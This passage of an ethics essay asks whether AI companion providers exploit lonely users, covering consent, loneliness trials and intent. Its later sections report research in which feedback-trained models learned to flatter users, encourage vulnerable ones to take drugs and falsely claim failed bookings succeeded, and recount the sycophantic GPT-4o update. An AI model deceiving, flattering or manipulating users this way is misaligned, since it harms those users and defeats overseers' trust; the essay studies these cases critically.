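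Vrousalis's measure, hours of work or effort, suits services that take people's time instead of their money less well than it may seem to. Hours spent talking to a companion for pleasure aren't work for the provider, any more than watching a film is work for the studio. Rating answers is closer to work, and so is creating characters on Character.AI for other people to talk to. But many users surely do these things for fun, and Vrousalis accepts that a freely given gift isn't exploitation even when the giver gets nothing in return. He also allows that people can be exploited without working, for example by selling a kidney, so his general definition could cover users' data too.

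Without a price, a judge can measure several other things:

- **What the provider earns from each user.** This is revenue from advertising and data minus the cost of service. An average hides what matters most, which is whether the provider earns more from its most dependent users and gives them anything extra in return.
- **How much time the design adds.** The provider can compare versions of its product, as the farewell experiments did with different replies to a goodbye. Added time counts against the provider only if users would rather have left.
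- **The price of avoiding the advertisements.** If the provider charges far more for an ad-free version than it loses in advertising revenue, the difference needs explaining.
- **What it does with the data.** A judge can compare what the provider collects with what the service needs, and find out whether it uses the rest against the person who supplied it.

That last use can cost a user far more than the data is worth. If the provider learns from the lonely man's own conversations that he would pay $105, it could move him to a paid plan at $104.

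## Weighing the user's consent and benefit

A provider accused of overcharging a lonely man for an AI companion at $45 a month has a good answer. He chose the companion knowing what it was and what it cost, and it makes his evenings better. The provider didn't have to offer it to him. If the company had made accounting software instead, he would have spent those evenings alone, and nobody would have accused it of anything. It has done more for him than the firms that sell him nothing.

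People defend sweatshops and price rises after natural disasters in the same way, and the argument is harder to answer than it looks.

### The non-worseness claim

Wertheimer named the principle behind this defence the non-worseness claim. In his version, if A has a right not to deal with B, and dealing is no worse for B than not dealing, then it can't be seriously wrong for A to deal with B unfairly. Applied to the $45 subscription, the argument has four premises:

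1. The provider may refuse to sell the man a companion at all.
2. He agrees to the sale, and both he and the provider gain from it.
3. The sale harms nobody else.
4. An act can't be seriously wrong if it is better for someone, and worse for nobody, than something the agent was free to do instead.

It follows that selling at $45 isn't seriously wrong, even if a fair price would be $8. The same goes for $104, because the companion is worth $105 to him and he would still gain a dollar.

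Zwolinski uses the claim to defend price gouging. Someone who brings generators to a disaster area and sells them at high prices helps the victims more than someone who stays home, yet people condemn only the seller.

On this argument, the price may be unfair, but that doesn't make the sale seriously wrong. A critic could reject the fourth premise and explain how a deal can be worse than no deal when it leaves nobody worse off. Or a critic could accept that premise and argue that one of the other three is false of a real product.

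### Four beliefs that conflict

Ferguson shows that the puzzle goes deeper, because four beliefs that most people would accept can't all be true:

- If both sides agree to a deal and gain from it, and it harms nobody else, making the deal is morally better than not making it.
- A deal is permissible only if it is fair.
- Permissible acts are morally better than impermissible ones.
- Nobody is ordinarily obliged to make a deal just because both sides would gain.

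Suppose $8 is the fair price for the companion. Selling it at $45 is unfair and therefore impermissible, but it is better than selling nothing, since both sides gain. If permissible acts always rank above impermissible ones, anything worse than an impermissible act must be impermissible too. So selling nothing is also impermissible, and the accounting-software firm wrongs every lonely person to whom it could have sold a companion at a profit. Ferguson calls this the paradox of exploitation.

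A utilitarian could accept that people ought to make every deal that benefits both sides, but this implies that a firm that has nothing to do with lonely people behaves worse than one that overcharges them. Another response is that fairness matters only as much as the people in the deal care about it. Ferguson objects that the very poor can seldom afford to turn down money for the sake of fairness, so on this view nobody could condemn an unfair deal with them. The same would be true of someone lonely enough to pay almost any price for company.

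Ferguson's own solution is to weaken the first belief. When mutually beneficial deals are possible, at least one must be better than no deal, but not all of them need to be. He can then rank a sale at $8 above no sale, and no sale above a sale at $45. A provider has no duty to sell companions, so it does nothing wrong by staying out of the market. But if it does sell them, it has a duty to sell them fairly, which the $45 sale breaks.

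This has the uncomfortable result that a provider unwilling to charge $8 would act better by withdrawing the companion than by charging $45, although the man would rather pay that than lose it. But the ranking is of the provider's conduct, and one can blame a company for its price without wanting anyone to shut the product down.

The solution also assumes that the provider could have offered fair terms. A company that charges $9.99 because it can't cover its costs at a lower price may have no fairer deal to offer, and in that case the objection to its price fails.

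### Other replies to the non-worseness claim

Adam Bailey argues that neither consequentialism nor an ethics of duties supports the idea that an act is permissible merely because it is better for other people than some permissible alternative. A consequentialist compares an act with the best thing the agent could have done, which here is to sell the companion at $8. Someone who believes in duties thinks that an act can benefit a person and still wrong him. A passer-by needn't give a beggar anything, but it would be wrong to pay him $50 to humiliate himself on camera, even if he was glad of the money.

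Bailey's reply shows that the fourth premise needs a defence. It doesn't show what is wrong with charging $45.

Michael Randall Barnes, who writes about sweatshops, thinks the non-worseness claim is too narrow because it only compares a deal with no deal. Even if a sweatshop job is better than no job, he argues, there is still a duty to change the conditions that make such jobs attractive. He seems right, but his reply supports a complaint about those conditions more than one about the price.

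Erik Malmqvist, discussing drug companies that run trials in poor countries, argues that exploiting people can be worse than neglecting them when the exploiter takes advantage of unjust background conditions. His argument applies to the man whose companion drove his friends away, because the provider would be profiting from its own wrong, but not to the widower, whose loneliness is nobody's fault.

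Ferguson's weaker claim therefore covers the most cases, since it requires only that the provider could have offered fair terms and didn't. Malmqvist's argument also holds, but only where an injustice caused the need.

### Whether consent cancels the unfairness

Ferguson, however, gives providers a different defence in his 2024 article. He argues that unfairness alone can't make a mutually beneficial deal wrong, because valid consent cancels the unfairness. He calls this the grounding problem.

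Consent often changes what other people may do, turning assault into a boxing match and theft into borrowing. Ferguson asks why it shouldn't also let someone waive a claim to a fair price. On one theory, having a right means controlling what others owe you, so a right includes the power to waive it. On the main rival theory, rights protect people's interests. The lonely man has an interest in a fair price, but he has an even greater interest in having the companion at all, and hardly anyone thinks he has a right to that. Ferguson concludes that it's hard to argue from interests that he has a right to the fair price but not to the sale itself.

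Ferguson also appeals to ordinary practice. People can validly agree to buy cigarettes and lottery tickets, which tend to leave them worse off, and they can give things away. He had an old smartwatch worth about $75 and thought of selling it to a neighbour for $20, but gave it to her instead. If an owner may sell a watch for $75 or give it away, it is odd to say that a buyer wrongs him by paying a price in between.

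One could object that the lonely man isn't giving the provider a gift and would pay less if he could. Ferguson replies that, if this mattered, whether a buyer or seller does wrong would depend on attitudes the other side may keep private. This reply is weaker as a defense of an AI company, because a provider that has studied how much its attached users will pay knows they aren't being generous.

Ferguson accepts that consent is invalid when it results from fraud, coercion, or pressure that leads people into mistakes. He defines coercion as getting someone to agree by threatening to do something one has no right to do. Unfair terms don't invalidate consent by themselves, because they needn't interfere with anyone's judgement. His example is an academic with a secure job who takes badly paid extra work to fund her photography. She understands the terms and could manage without the money.

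He seems right about her, and about a well-paid accountant who spends $45 a month on a companion because it amuses him. The accountant may be overpaying, but he could drop the subscription tomorrow and hardly notice. The argument is much less convincing for the widow whose provider raised its price to $300. On Ferguson's own account, whether her consent was valid depends on whether the company had a right to take the companion away. The non-worseness claim assumes in its first premise that the company had that right.

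### Whether companions make people less lonely

Both defences are much easier to make if the user benefits. The example assumes that the companion is worth $105 a month to the man, but how companions affect real users is an empirical question. Researchers have studied loneliness more than any other outcome.

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), a set of six studies led by the same researcher as the later work on farewells, reports the most favourable results. Longer trials followed. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, compared text with two kinds of voice chat, and personal conversations with other kinds of conversation. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) asked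 people either to chat with a companion or to play word games every day. Researchers at the University of British Columbia tested a supportive AI "friend" on first-year students (*Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, UBC, 2026). The largest trial, a French study called *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), asked people to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice.

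| Trial | People and length | Comparison | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues, single session | One conversation of 15 minutes | Talking to a person, watching videos, doing nothing | Fell about as much as after talking to a person, and more than after videos |
| De Freitas and colleagues, daily sessions | About 1,100 people, one week | No companion | Fell 6 or 7 points more on a 100-point scale |
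| UBC | 296 students, two weeks | Texting another student, or writing one sentence in a journal | No better than the journal; fell only among those who texted a student |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 people, three weeks | Word games | No overall effect |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 people, four weeks | Other versions of the chatbot | No significant difference between versions |
| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 French adults, four weeks | Life as usual | Rose |

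The one-week result is less impressive than it first appeared. Loneliness fell by an average of 16 points among people who used the companion, according to the researchers' account in To Vima's *Can AI make us less lonely?*, but UX Tigers points out that it also fell by 10 points in the comparison group. The researchers say this happened because a week of daily questions about their feelings made people in that group think somebody cared.

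De Freitas and colleagues also tested which qualities of a chatbot reduce loneliness. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a friendly, empathetic version reduced it the most, a helpful version without warmth reduced it a little, and a version designed to be useless did not reduce it.

The trials conflict less than they appear to in the table. De Freitas and colleagues asked people how lonely they felt just before and just after a conversation, while participants in the longer trials reported how their lives were going. A companion could cheer someone up every night without making them less lonely in general. The Canadian students' moods improved, but their loneliness fell no more than that of students who kept a journal. Texting a fellow student reduced loneliness, though only by about 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

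The French trial is the most awkward for providers. The people who talked to an AI became lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with their lives, and they ate more dinners alone. They also spent less time with friends and family, although they enjoyed the conversations, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*. So a user can sincerely say that he likes his AI companion and still be worse off for having it.

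A trial with more than 12,000 people can detect changes too small for any of them to notice, so this result is better evidence that the average effect was bad than that it was large. The participants were also talking to an AI because researchers had asked them to, whereas people who seek out an AI companion may get more from it, or may be more inclined to let it replace other company.

The non-worseness claim compares the deal with no deal, so the most relevant comparison group is people who carry on as usual. The French trial had such a group, but everyone in the MIT and OpenAI trial used a chatbot, so its null result doesn't show that chatbots are harmless. Texting a fellow student is a fair comparison for a first-year who might otherwise have got to know her classmates, but not for a housebound man of 85.

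### Effects over a year, and on heavy or isolated users

None of these trials lasted more than four weeks, while the man in the example has been paying for a year. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about 12 months later. People who were more involved with their chatbots at the start tended to stay more involved, and those who stayed involved had slightly lower well-being.

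This link is small. If one user initially used the chatbot one standard deviation more intensively than another, her continued use predicted well-being only about 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later. Time spent with others in person accounted for much of the link. More involved users spent less time with others, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

The survey can't show which came first, because it measured time with other people only once, at the end. Someone who has fallen out with his friends may talk to a chatbot more as a result. The heaviest users were also less likely to answer the second survey, so it partly misses the people who might have been affected most. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) reports another survey, which followed 2,149 adults in four countries for a year. According to PsyPost,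 it suggests that turning to chatbots when lonely may make people lonelier.

In the MIT and OpenAI trial, too, participants who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version they had. Since they chose how much to use it, the chatbot may not be the cause.

Heavy use isn't inevitable, though. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that when Guingrich and Graziano checked on their participants four weeks after the study, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

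Isolated people have the most to gain from a companion, but the evidence on them is poor. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that few of the Canadian students were very lonely and that the pairs who texted each other had first met in person. According to UBC's account of the study, Elizabeth Dunn, one of the researchers, thinks more isolated people might still benefit from a chatbot.

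Studies of older people have mixed results. The most encouraging study in *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* compared 30 older adults who lived alone and were given an AI care robot with 30 who had none. Over two months, the robot group improved more in loneliness, isolation and depression. But *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pooled three small trials, with 190 people in all, and found no significant effect on loneliness. Its estimate was so imprecise that it is compatible with a very large benefit or a large harm.

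Averages may also hide opposite effects on different users. Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 people from a Chinese-language community who were in romantic relationships with AI for *The AI Amplifier Effect*. They concluded that a companion tends to intensify whatever emotional state the user is already in, which helps some people and harms others. Thirty interviews can't establish this, but if it is right, a provider could truthfully report that its average user is no lonelier while its most dependent users get worse.

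So the second premise of the non-worseness claim, that the user gains, is plausible for a single evening but doubtful over weeks or months. Relief from loneliness isn't the only possible benefit, since someone who writes stories with a chatbot for fun gets what he pays for even if he is just as lonely afterwards. But a provider that defends its prices by claiming to relieve loneliness should have evidence that covers the months people pay for and includes the users who pay most.

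If a user is worse off than he would have been without the companion, the non-worseness claim doesn't apply to him, and any exploitation of him is harmful. The provider could still appeal to consent alone, since people may agree to buy things that are bad for them, as smokers do after reading the warning on the packet. But a user who believes that his companion is making him less lonely hasn't agreed to become lonelier.

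The third premise, that the sale harms nobody else, is also doubtful. Zhang and colleagues point out that when someone spends his evenings with an AI companion, his friends and family lose time with him. An ordinary hobby can have the same effect, so this is a weak reason to call the sale wrong, but it does mean a provider can't assume the sale affects only itself and the user.

### Consent at the start and a year later

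The man whose provider moved his companion's memory to a plan that costs $40 a month instead of $10 could have left easily when he first subscribed, but he didn't know then how attached he would become. By the time the price rose, he knew what he stood to lose, but leaving had become hard.

Providers point out that subscribers can cancel at any time, which does protect someone who has lost interest. An attached user can cancel just as easily but would find it hard to lose the assistant, so the fact that he keeps paying is weak evidence that he finds the terms acceptable.

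Dependent people can still give valid consent. A patient who will die without an operation can validly agree to it, even though she has no acceptable alternative. If attachment made consent invalid, a provider could never properly renew an attached user's subscription, even at $8.

The patient's consent permits the surgeon to operate, but it doesn't prove that the bill was reasonable. Similarly, the man's consent means that the provider doesn't wrong him by keeping him as a customer. Whether it also excuses the new price depends on how the provider got him to agree.

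Ferguson allows that consent may come in degrees. If someone threatens to flick your ear unless you hand over a bite of your sandwich, the threat is wrong but so slight that your consent might be partly valid. He prefers to say that consent excuses an unfair deal only once the consent's validity passes some threshold, which he doesn't specify. For AI companions, this suggests looking at how much the user would lose by refusing. A threat to remove a chatbot might barely weaken the user's consent if they have had it for a week, but might weaken it far more if they have confided in it for years.

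### Preferences the product has shaped

A user may have no complaint because he has come to want what the provider sells. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when someone has adjusted it to the options available. Jon Elster's example is the fox in the fable, who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. A man who has lost touch with his friends may likewise decide that people are tiring and that he prefers his AI companion.

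Some evidence suggests that what people want from chatbots changes with use. Among the 331 people in Zhang and colleagues' survey who still used chatbots after a year, the number who described the relationship as some form of companionship rose from 173 to 217. Those who had used chatbots intensively at the start used them more for companionship a year later, even after the researchers accounted for how they had first used them.

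If users grow keener on an AI companion as they use it, that doesn't show that anyone manipulated them. People also come to like olives and opera through exposure, and discounting every preference that developed through using a product would mean discounting most of what people enjoy. De Freitas and colleagues found that people underestimated how much an AI companion would relieve their loneliness, so some users who grow keener on companions may be correcting that mistake.

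The philosopher John Christman suggests a better test, which is whether the person would have resisted the process that formed his preference if he had paid attention to it. A user would probably not mind learning that he grew fond of his companion because it remembered his stories and made him laugh, but he might well mind learning that the provider had tested dozens of versions and kept the one that made users feel guilty about seeing friends.

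If a user would mind learning that an assistant had used guilt to influence him, his present satisfaction is a weak defence of the provider. He may be better off by his own standards, but the provider changed those standards in its own favour. A fairer test is what he wanted before, and whether he still sees the people and does the things he used to care about. But some people will learn about the guilt and say they don't care because they are happier now, and it is hard to see who would be entitled to overrule them.

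### Whether the provider may still refuse to deal

Someone with a boat has no duty to row strangers across a lake. But once she has taken a passenger halfway, she can't stop and ask for ten times the fare, even though he is free to swim and she never had to take him. She lost her right to refuse him when she rowed him to a place where refusing would leave him worse off than if they had never met.

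A provider that has cultivated a user's reliance may be in a similar position. It owed the lonely man nothing before he subscribed. But if it then encouraged him to confide in its companion every night and discouraged him from seeing other people, he may have no easy way back to the life he had before, even if the companion were taken away.

People can suffer badly when companions change or disappear. When Replika removed its erotic role-play in 2023, moderators of its users' Reddit forum posted suicide hotline numbers, and Pang and colleagues compare the users' grief to that of people who had lost a human partner. One woman they interviewed feared losing her companion because of the platform's rules. It told her, "As you exist, so do I commit myself." The company was selling a companion that made this promise, though the company itself had presumably made no such commitment.

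An obvious objection is that every good business creates reliance. A café owner may close the café or raise the price of coffee even if the regulars love the place. If attachment alone created duties, providers would be punished for making something people like.

The café's customers, by contrast, can take their friendships and habits elsewhere, and the owner hasn't tried to stop them from having friends outside. A provider's duty should therefore depend on what it did to create the reliance and how hard it has made leaving. A company that lets users export their companions and never pretends they are permanent keeps most of its freedom to stop offering them.

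A provider that has encouraged users to rely on a companion plausibly has a duty to give them time and help to leave, and not to use the threat of withdrawing it to get better terms for itself. The duty can't be to keep the companion running forever, because companies go bankrupt, old models become expensive to maintain, and a feature may turn out to be dangerous.

If there is such a duty, it undermines both defences. The first premise of the non-worseness claim is false, because the provider isn't free to withdraw the companion however it likes. On Ferguson's own definition, a user is coerced if he pays to prevent a withdrawal that the provider has no right to make, so his consent doesn't excuse the unfair price.

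The widow is the clearest example. Over two years, the company's service had become her only way to talk to something like her husband. If the company had no right to cut her off for refusing to pay $300 a month, the $285 increase is unfair even though she agreed to it. A new customer offered the same price on the first day could decline and be no worse off.

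## Deciding whether exploitation requires intent

The company that raised the widow's price to $300 did so knowingly, because it had studied how much customers in her position would pay. Most providers accused of exploitation can give a more innocent explanation. A model may have learned during training to flatter lonely people, or pricing software may have found the most profitable price by trial and error, without any employee deciding to take advantage of anyone. Philosophers disagree about whether the lack of intent would be a defence.

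### Four standards

Suppose a provider's most attached users pay $45 a month for a companion when a fair price would be $8. Before calling this exploitation, a judge might demand proof of any of four things:

- **Intent to exploit.** The provider set out to charge these users more than is fair.
- **Intent to gain.** The provider set out to make money from them, whether or not it thought about fairness.
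- **Awareness.** The provider believes that what it earns from them wrongs them, even if overcharging them was never its aim.
- **Culpable failure to notice.** The provider doesn't realise that it is wronging them, but it should.

Intent to gain is the easiest kind of intent to prove, but it is weak evidence of exploitation because nearly every business has it. Its absence is more informative: if a billing error doubles some users' fees, most people would call that a mistake until the company finds out and keeps the money.

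Requiring an intent to exploit is too strict. *Are we all exploiters?* (Ferguson 2020) describes a firm that opens a shop in a region because it wants a presence there. It foresees that local conditions will let it pay its few employees an unfair wage, but the saving hardly matters to it. The firm is still to blame for underpaying them, even though this is a side effect of its plan. Likewise, a provider might launch an AI companion in a new country to get there before a rival, foreseeing that isolated pensioners will end up paying far too much. It couldn't excuse itself by saying that it wasn't after the pensioners' money.

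That leaves awareness and culpable failure to notice, along with the possibility that a judge needn't look into the provider's mind at all.

### The case for ignoring the exploiter's state of mind

In *Exploitation, Intentionality and Injustice*, Steiner (2017) argues that exploitation need not be intentional, because it is a form of injustice and people can commit an injustice without meaning to. If a traveller takes the wrong suitcase from an airport carousel, its owner has a right to get it back, whatever the traveller intended. Steiner cites Immanuel Kant, who held that duties of justice concern how people act towards each other and that motives belong to the study of virtue. A man who repays a loan only because he fears a lawsuit has given the lender everything he owes her, and if he forgets to repay it, he still owes her the money.

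Steiner's own theory allows for exploitation that nobody planned or even foresaw. It implies that the bidder who won the car cheaply because of a theft exploited the seller, even if he didn't know about the theft and the thief had never heard of the auction.

This view favors the person who loses. The lonely man pays the same $45 whether an executive or a piece of software picked him out, and his claim to the extra $37 doesn't seem to depend on which it was. But calling someone an exploiter also accuses him, and the winning bidder has done nothing blameworthy. It might be better to say that something bad happened to the seller without saying that the bidder acted wrongly.

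### Why Ferguson adds a second condition

Ferguson thinks a theory that looks only at the terms of a deal will find exploitation almost everywhere. He takes the bus to work most mornings, and imagines a return ticket costs $5. On some days he badly needs the trip, because he has a class to teach or the weather is bad, and on others he could easily skip it. If a fair price divides the gain equally, it should change from day to day. Since the fare doesn't change, most of his trips are unfair, sometimes to him and sometimes to the bus company. The same would be true of someone who pays $20 a month for an AI assistant and needs it much more in the month her thesis is due.

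Theories based on past injustice don't avoid this result, because nearly everything people own has some injustice in its history. So if exploitation is just unfair dealing, almost everyone who bought breakfast this morning was an exploiter or a victim. Ferguson sees two problems with that:

- **The scope problem.** If nearly every deal is exploitative, there seems to be little point in singling out sweatshops or price gouging.
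- **The blame problem.** People who call someone an exploiter mean to blame him. But in most unfair deals nobody can tell which side got too much, so there is nobody to blame.

A wrong can be very common. The philosopher Peter Singer argues that nearly all wealthy people do wrong by giving too little to the poor. Ferguson accepts that this is possible, but points out that we know roughly who the wealthy are, whereas we don't know who gained unfairly from a bus ticket.

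Ferguson doubts that the cases people call exploitation are just the most unfair ones, or those with the most vulnerable victims. Sweatshops generally offer better pay and conditions than rag-picking, and rag-pickers are more vulnerable than sweatshop workers, but people complain of exploitation mainly in sweatshops.

The scope problem is less serious for someone who judges terms by the competitive price. The bus fare can be competitive every day, however much Ferguson needs the trip. Ferguson reads Wertheimer's competitive price as the price in a just market, which makes all of history's injustices relevant again, but others don't have to accept that reading. Someone who also requires the gain to come from the other person's vulnerability can exclude most breakfasts. The blame problem is harder to avoid. A provider could charge well above the competitive price and profit from its users'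 loneliness without having had any way of knowing that it was doing either.

Ferguson therefore adds a condition about what the gainer believes, and he reaches it by ruling out stronger ones. Requiring knowledge would be too strict. He imagines a man who thinks it unfair to sell anything at an odd-numbered price on a Tuesday, and who sells an apple for $151 on a Tuesday. The seller correctly believes he is cheating his customer, and he is to blame for it, even though his reason is too silly for the belief to count as knowledge.

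Requiring a belief that the deal is unfair would also be too strict. Suppose a trader thinks, as Vrousalis does, that exploitation is about domination. He believes that he exploits his customer by dominating her, but he mistakenly thinks the price is fair. He too is to blame, although he never believed that the deal was unfair. Like the apple seller, he believes that his gain wrongs the other person.

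On Ferguson's final account, A exploits B if and only if A gains unfairly from B and A either believes that this gain wrongs B or is culpably unaware that it does. He uses terms from criminal law for the two conditions, calling the unfair gain the *actus reus* (guilty act) and the belief or culpable unawareness the *mens rea* (guilty mind).

Ferguson includes negligence because of slavery. Some slaveholders believed in a natural hierarchy of races and so didn't think they were wronging anyone. They were still exploiters, Ferguson explains, because they should have known better.

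A referee gave Ferguson a harder case, in which a slaveholder has doubts about slavery and studies the question, but can find only propaganda in its favour to read. If his ignorance is innocent, the slaveholder meets neither version of the second condition. Ferguson accepts that this man doesn't exploit his slaves, but adds that such people must have been extremely rare and that the other wrongs of slavery remain. Many readers will find this hard to accept, because it means that whether a slave is exploited depends on what his owner has been able to read.

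### What the two accounts disagree about

Steiner and Ferguson could agree on nearly every fact about the well-read slaveholder, including that the slave has suffered a grave injustice, that the owner has gained from it, and that the owner isn't to blame for his ignorance. They would still disagree about whether to call it exploitation. Steiner's usage fits the victim's complaint, while Ferguson's fits an accusation against the person who gained.

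So the dispute is largely about when to blame. Ferguson's later work suggests he doesn't think the word "exploitation" always matters much. In his 2024 article on consent, he treats exploitation and unfair dealing as the same thing for simplicity, while noting that this has many problems.

Part of the dispute is about more than the word, however. Ferguson holds that a person who takes a gain he believes wrongs someone shows her disrespect, and that this is a further wrong on top of the unfair terms. If he is right, the lonely man has one complaint against a provider that overcharges him by accident and two against one that does so knowingly. This seems correct, since most people would be angrier to find a memo showing that a provider knew it was overcharging them than to learn that a badly designed pricing test was the cause.

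Someone judging a provider can avoid the dispute by reporting separately on the terms and on what the provider knew or should have known. Suppose automated price tests result in a $45 price for attached users in January, and the company first has reason to suspect this in June. The company is to blame from June onward, but the man has paid $37 too much every month since January. He has a good claim to all of that money on either view, since Ferguson agrees that unfair terms are wrong even when they aren't exploitation.

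### Targeting that nobody ordered

Experiments show that models can learn to take advantage of people without being told to, so a claim that nobody intended the exploitation can be plausible. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another model. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot towards the replies that had earned the best ratings.

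The experiments used four settings, in which users talked about a problem such as drug use as if to a therapist, tried to book a ticket, asked whether to try something harmful, or asked about politics. The main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all of these conversations. Within a few rounds of further training, it was encouraging users to take drugs and telling others that failed bookings had gone through.

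All of the users in those tests rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic. For the therapy conversations, the researchers therefore made most users sensible and had only a small share reward harmful encouragement. The background information about these susceptible users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their worst impulses, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The same result appeared when the background information marked out the susceptible users in other ways.

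Adding standard safety examples did little to prevent the behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but it learned to talk people out of travelling instead.

Williams and colleagues used simulated users and built an environment in which a model earned reward for harming some of them. Their experiments establish that a developer who rewards user approval can get a model that preys on a minority of users, even without trying to produce one. The experiments can't show how often commercial training produces such models.

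Later research suggests that flattery is a common result of this kind of training. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes sycophancy as a product of reward systems that can't easily distinguish helpfulness from agreement. But whether a model singles out susceptible users seems to depend on what information it has about them, according to *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026).

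In one experiment, researchers trained a chatbot to please simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, and varied the share of these users from none to half. They then tested it on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. Before training, the model told about 34% of the posters voted at fault that they weren't in the wrong. Training without validation-seekers left this figure about the same, but each ten-percentage-point increase in their share raised it by three or four points.

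The model had no information about which users wanted validation, so it became more lenient with everyone. It still distinguished posters who were at fault from those who weren't about as well as before, but it sided with posters on weaker grounds. Asking for honesty made little difference. The rate at which the model sided with posters at fault rose by 11 points among those who asked to be told if they were wrong, and by 13 points among those who made no request.

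When the researchers stated each user's goal during training, the model instead learned to target users who wanted validation. It sided with them at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with other people.

This matters for products that remember their users. Zhang and colleagues found that a user's opening message was a poor guide to what he wanted. An assistant with a year of someone's conversations knows far more about him, so personalisation could shift it from flattering users in general to flattering those most susceptible. I infer this from results with a small model and simulated users, but a provider can check it in its own data.

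The experiment also tested a reward that didn't mention agreement, in which another model rated the quality of the whole conversation. The leniency shrank by only about a quarter, probably because the ratings still reflected how pleased the users seemed. A company could therefore choose a respectable goal and still get the same behaviour.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

The flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is the best-documented case of a provider producing such behaviour in a real product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on many signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. The update gave users' ratings a role in training and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked good on its own, but OpenAI thinks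 that together they may have made the model flatter users.

*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI's first explanation, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI also had measures of approval other than ratings. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, published in *The New York Times*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. Four of them said that when OpenAI tested several candidate versions on a sample of users, people preferred the one staff called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

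The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH, and a member of the team said it felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. According to OpenAI, some testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. However, three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

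According to both accounts, the people in charge weighed the testers' doubts against the good results with users and released the update. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users quickly complained about absurd praise, and by Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

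The earlier version, called GG, had flattered users too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't restore an even earlier version because it wanted to keep GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o in August, was less validating.

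*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's users have argued about whether its flattery is a by-product of training or a business decision to keep people engaged. For this update, both sides were partly right. The flattery seems to have emerged from training without anyone wanting it, but people who had heard a warning about the model then decided to release the model.

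### Before and after the provider knows

The table applies the four standards to OpenAI on either side of Sunday, April 27, when it concluded that something was wrong.

| Standard | Before April 27 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Intent to exploit | No evidence | No evidence |
| Intent to gain | Met: daily return counted in the update's favour | Met: the company still tracked how often users came back |
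| Awareness that the gain wrongs users | Doubtful: staff disliked the tone, which is not the same as thinking it wronged anyone | Much more plausible, especially while GG remained in use |
| Culpable failure to notice | Strong case | Strong only for effects it still hadn't looked for |

The case for negligence before the release depends on what OpenAI could already have known. OpenAI had instructed the model in its guidelines to avoid sycophancy. Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022, and published research in 2023 showing that models of human preference often favour flattering answers over accurate ones, as Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* notes. OpenAI still had no pre-release test for sycophancy. *Position* (2026) calls sycophancy "a predictable failure mode", but it is easier to see as predictable after April 2025, so the older warnings are better evidence of what OpenAI could have known.

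Some warnings came from inside OpenAI, where researchers worried in 2020 about people who became dependent on Replika, which then ran on the company's technology. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep users coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

After April 27 the company could no longer claim not to know about the flattery. On May 2 it wrote that such behaviour could raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. But a provider needs some time to fix a problem, so knowing about it doesn't immediately make the provider an exploiter. Withdrawing HH within days was a reasonable response. Keeping GG is harder to judge, because going back further would have made the product worse at other things people relied on. Needing more time becomes a weaker defence the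 longer a company earns money from behaviour it believes harms some of its users.

In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Wanting more users is only intent to gain. But OpenAI knew by then that one way of increasing use had hurt people. A company that knows this ought to check where its growth is coming from, even under pressure from competitors.

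None of this proves that OpenAI exploited anyone, because exploitation requires an unfair gain, whatever the company knew or intended. ChatGPT carried no advertising in 2025, so OpenAI could gain only indirectly from free users who chatted for longer, for example if they later subscribed.

### Companies that avoid finding out

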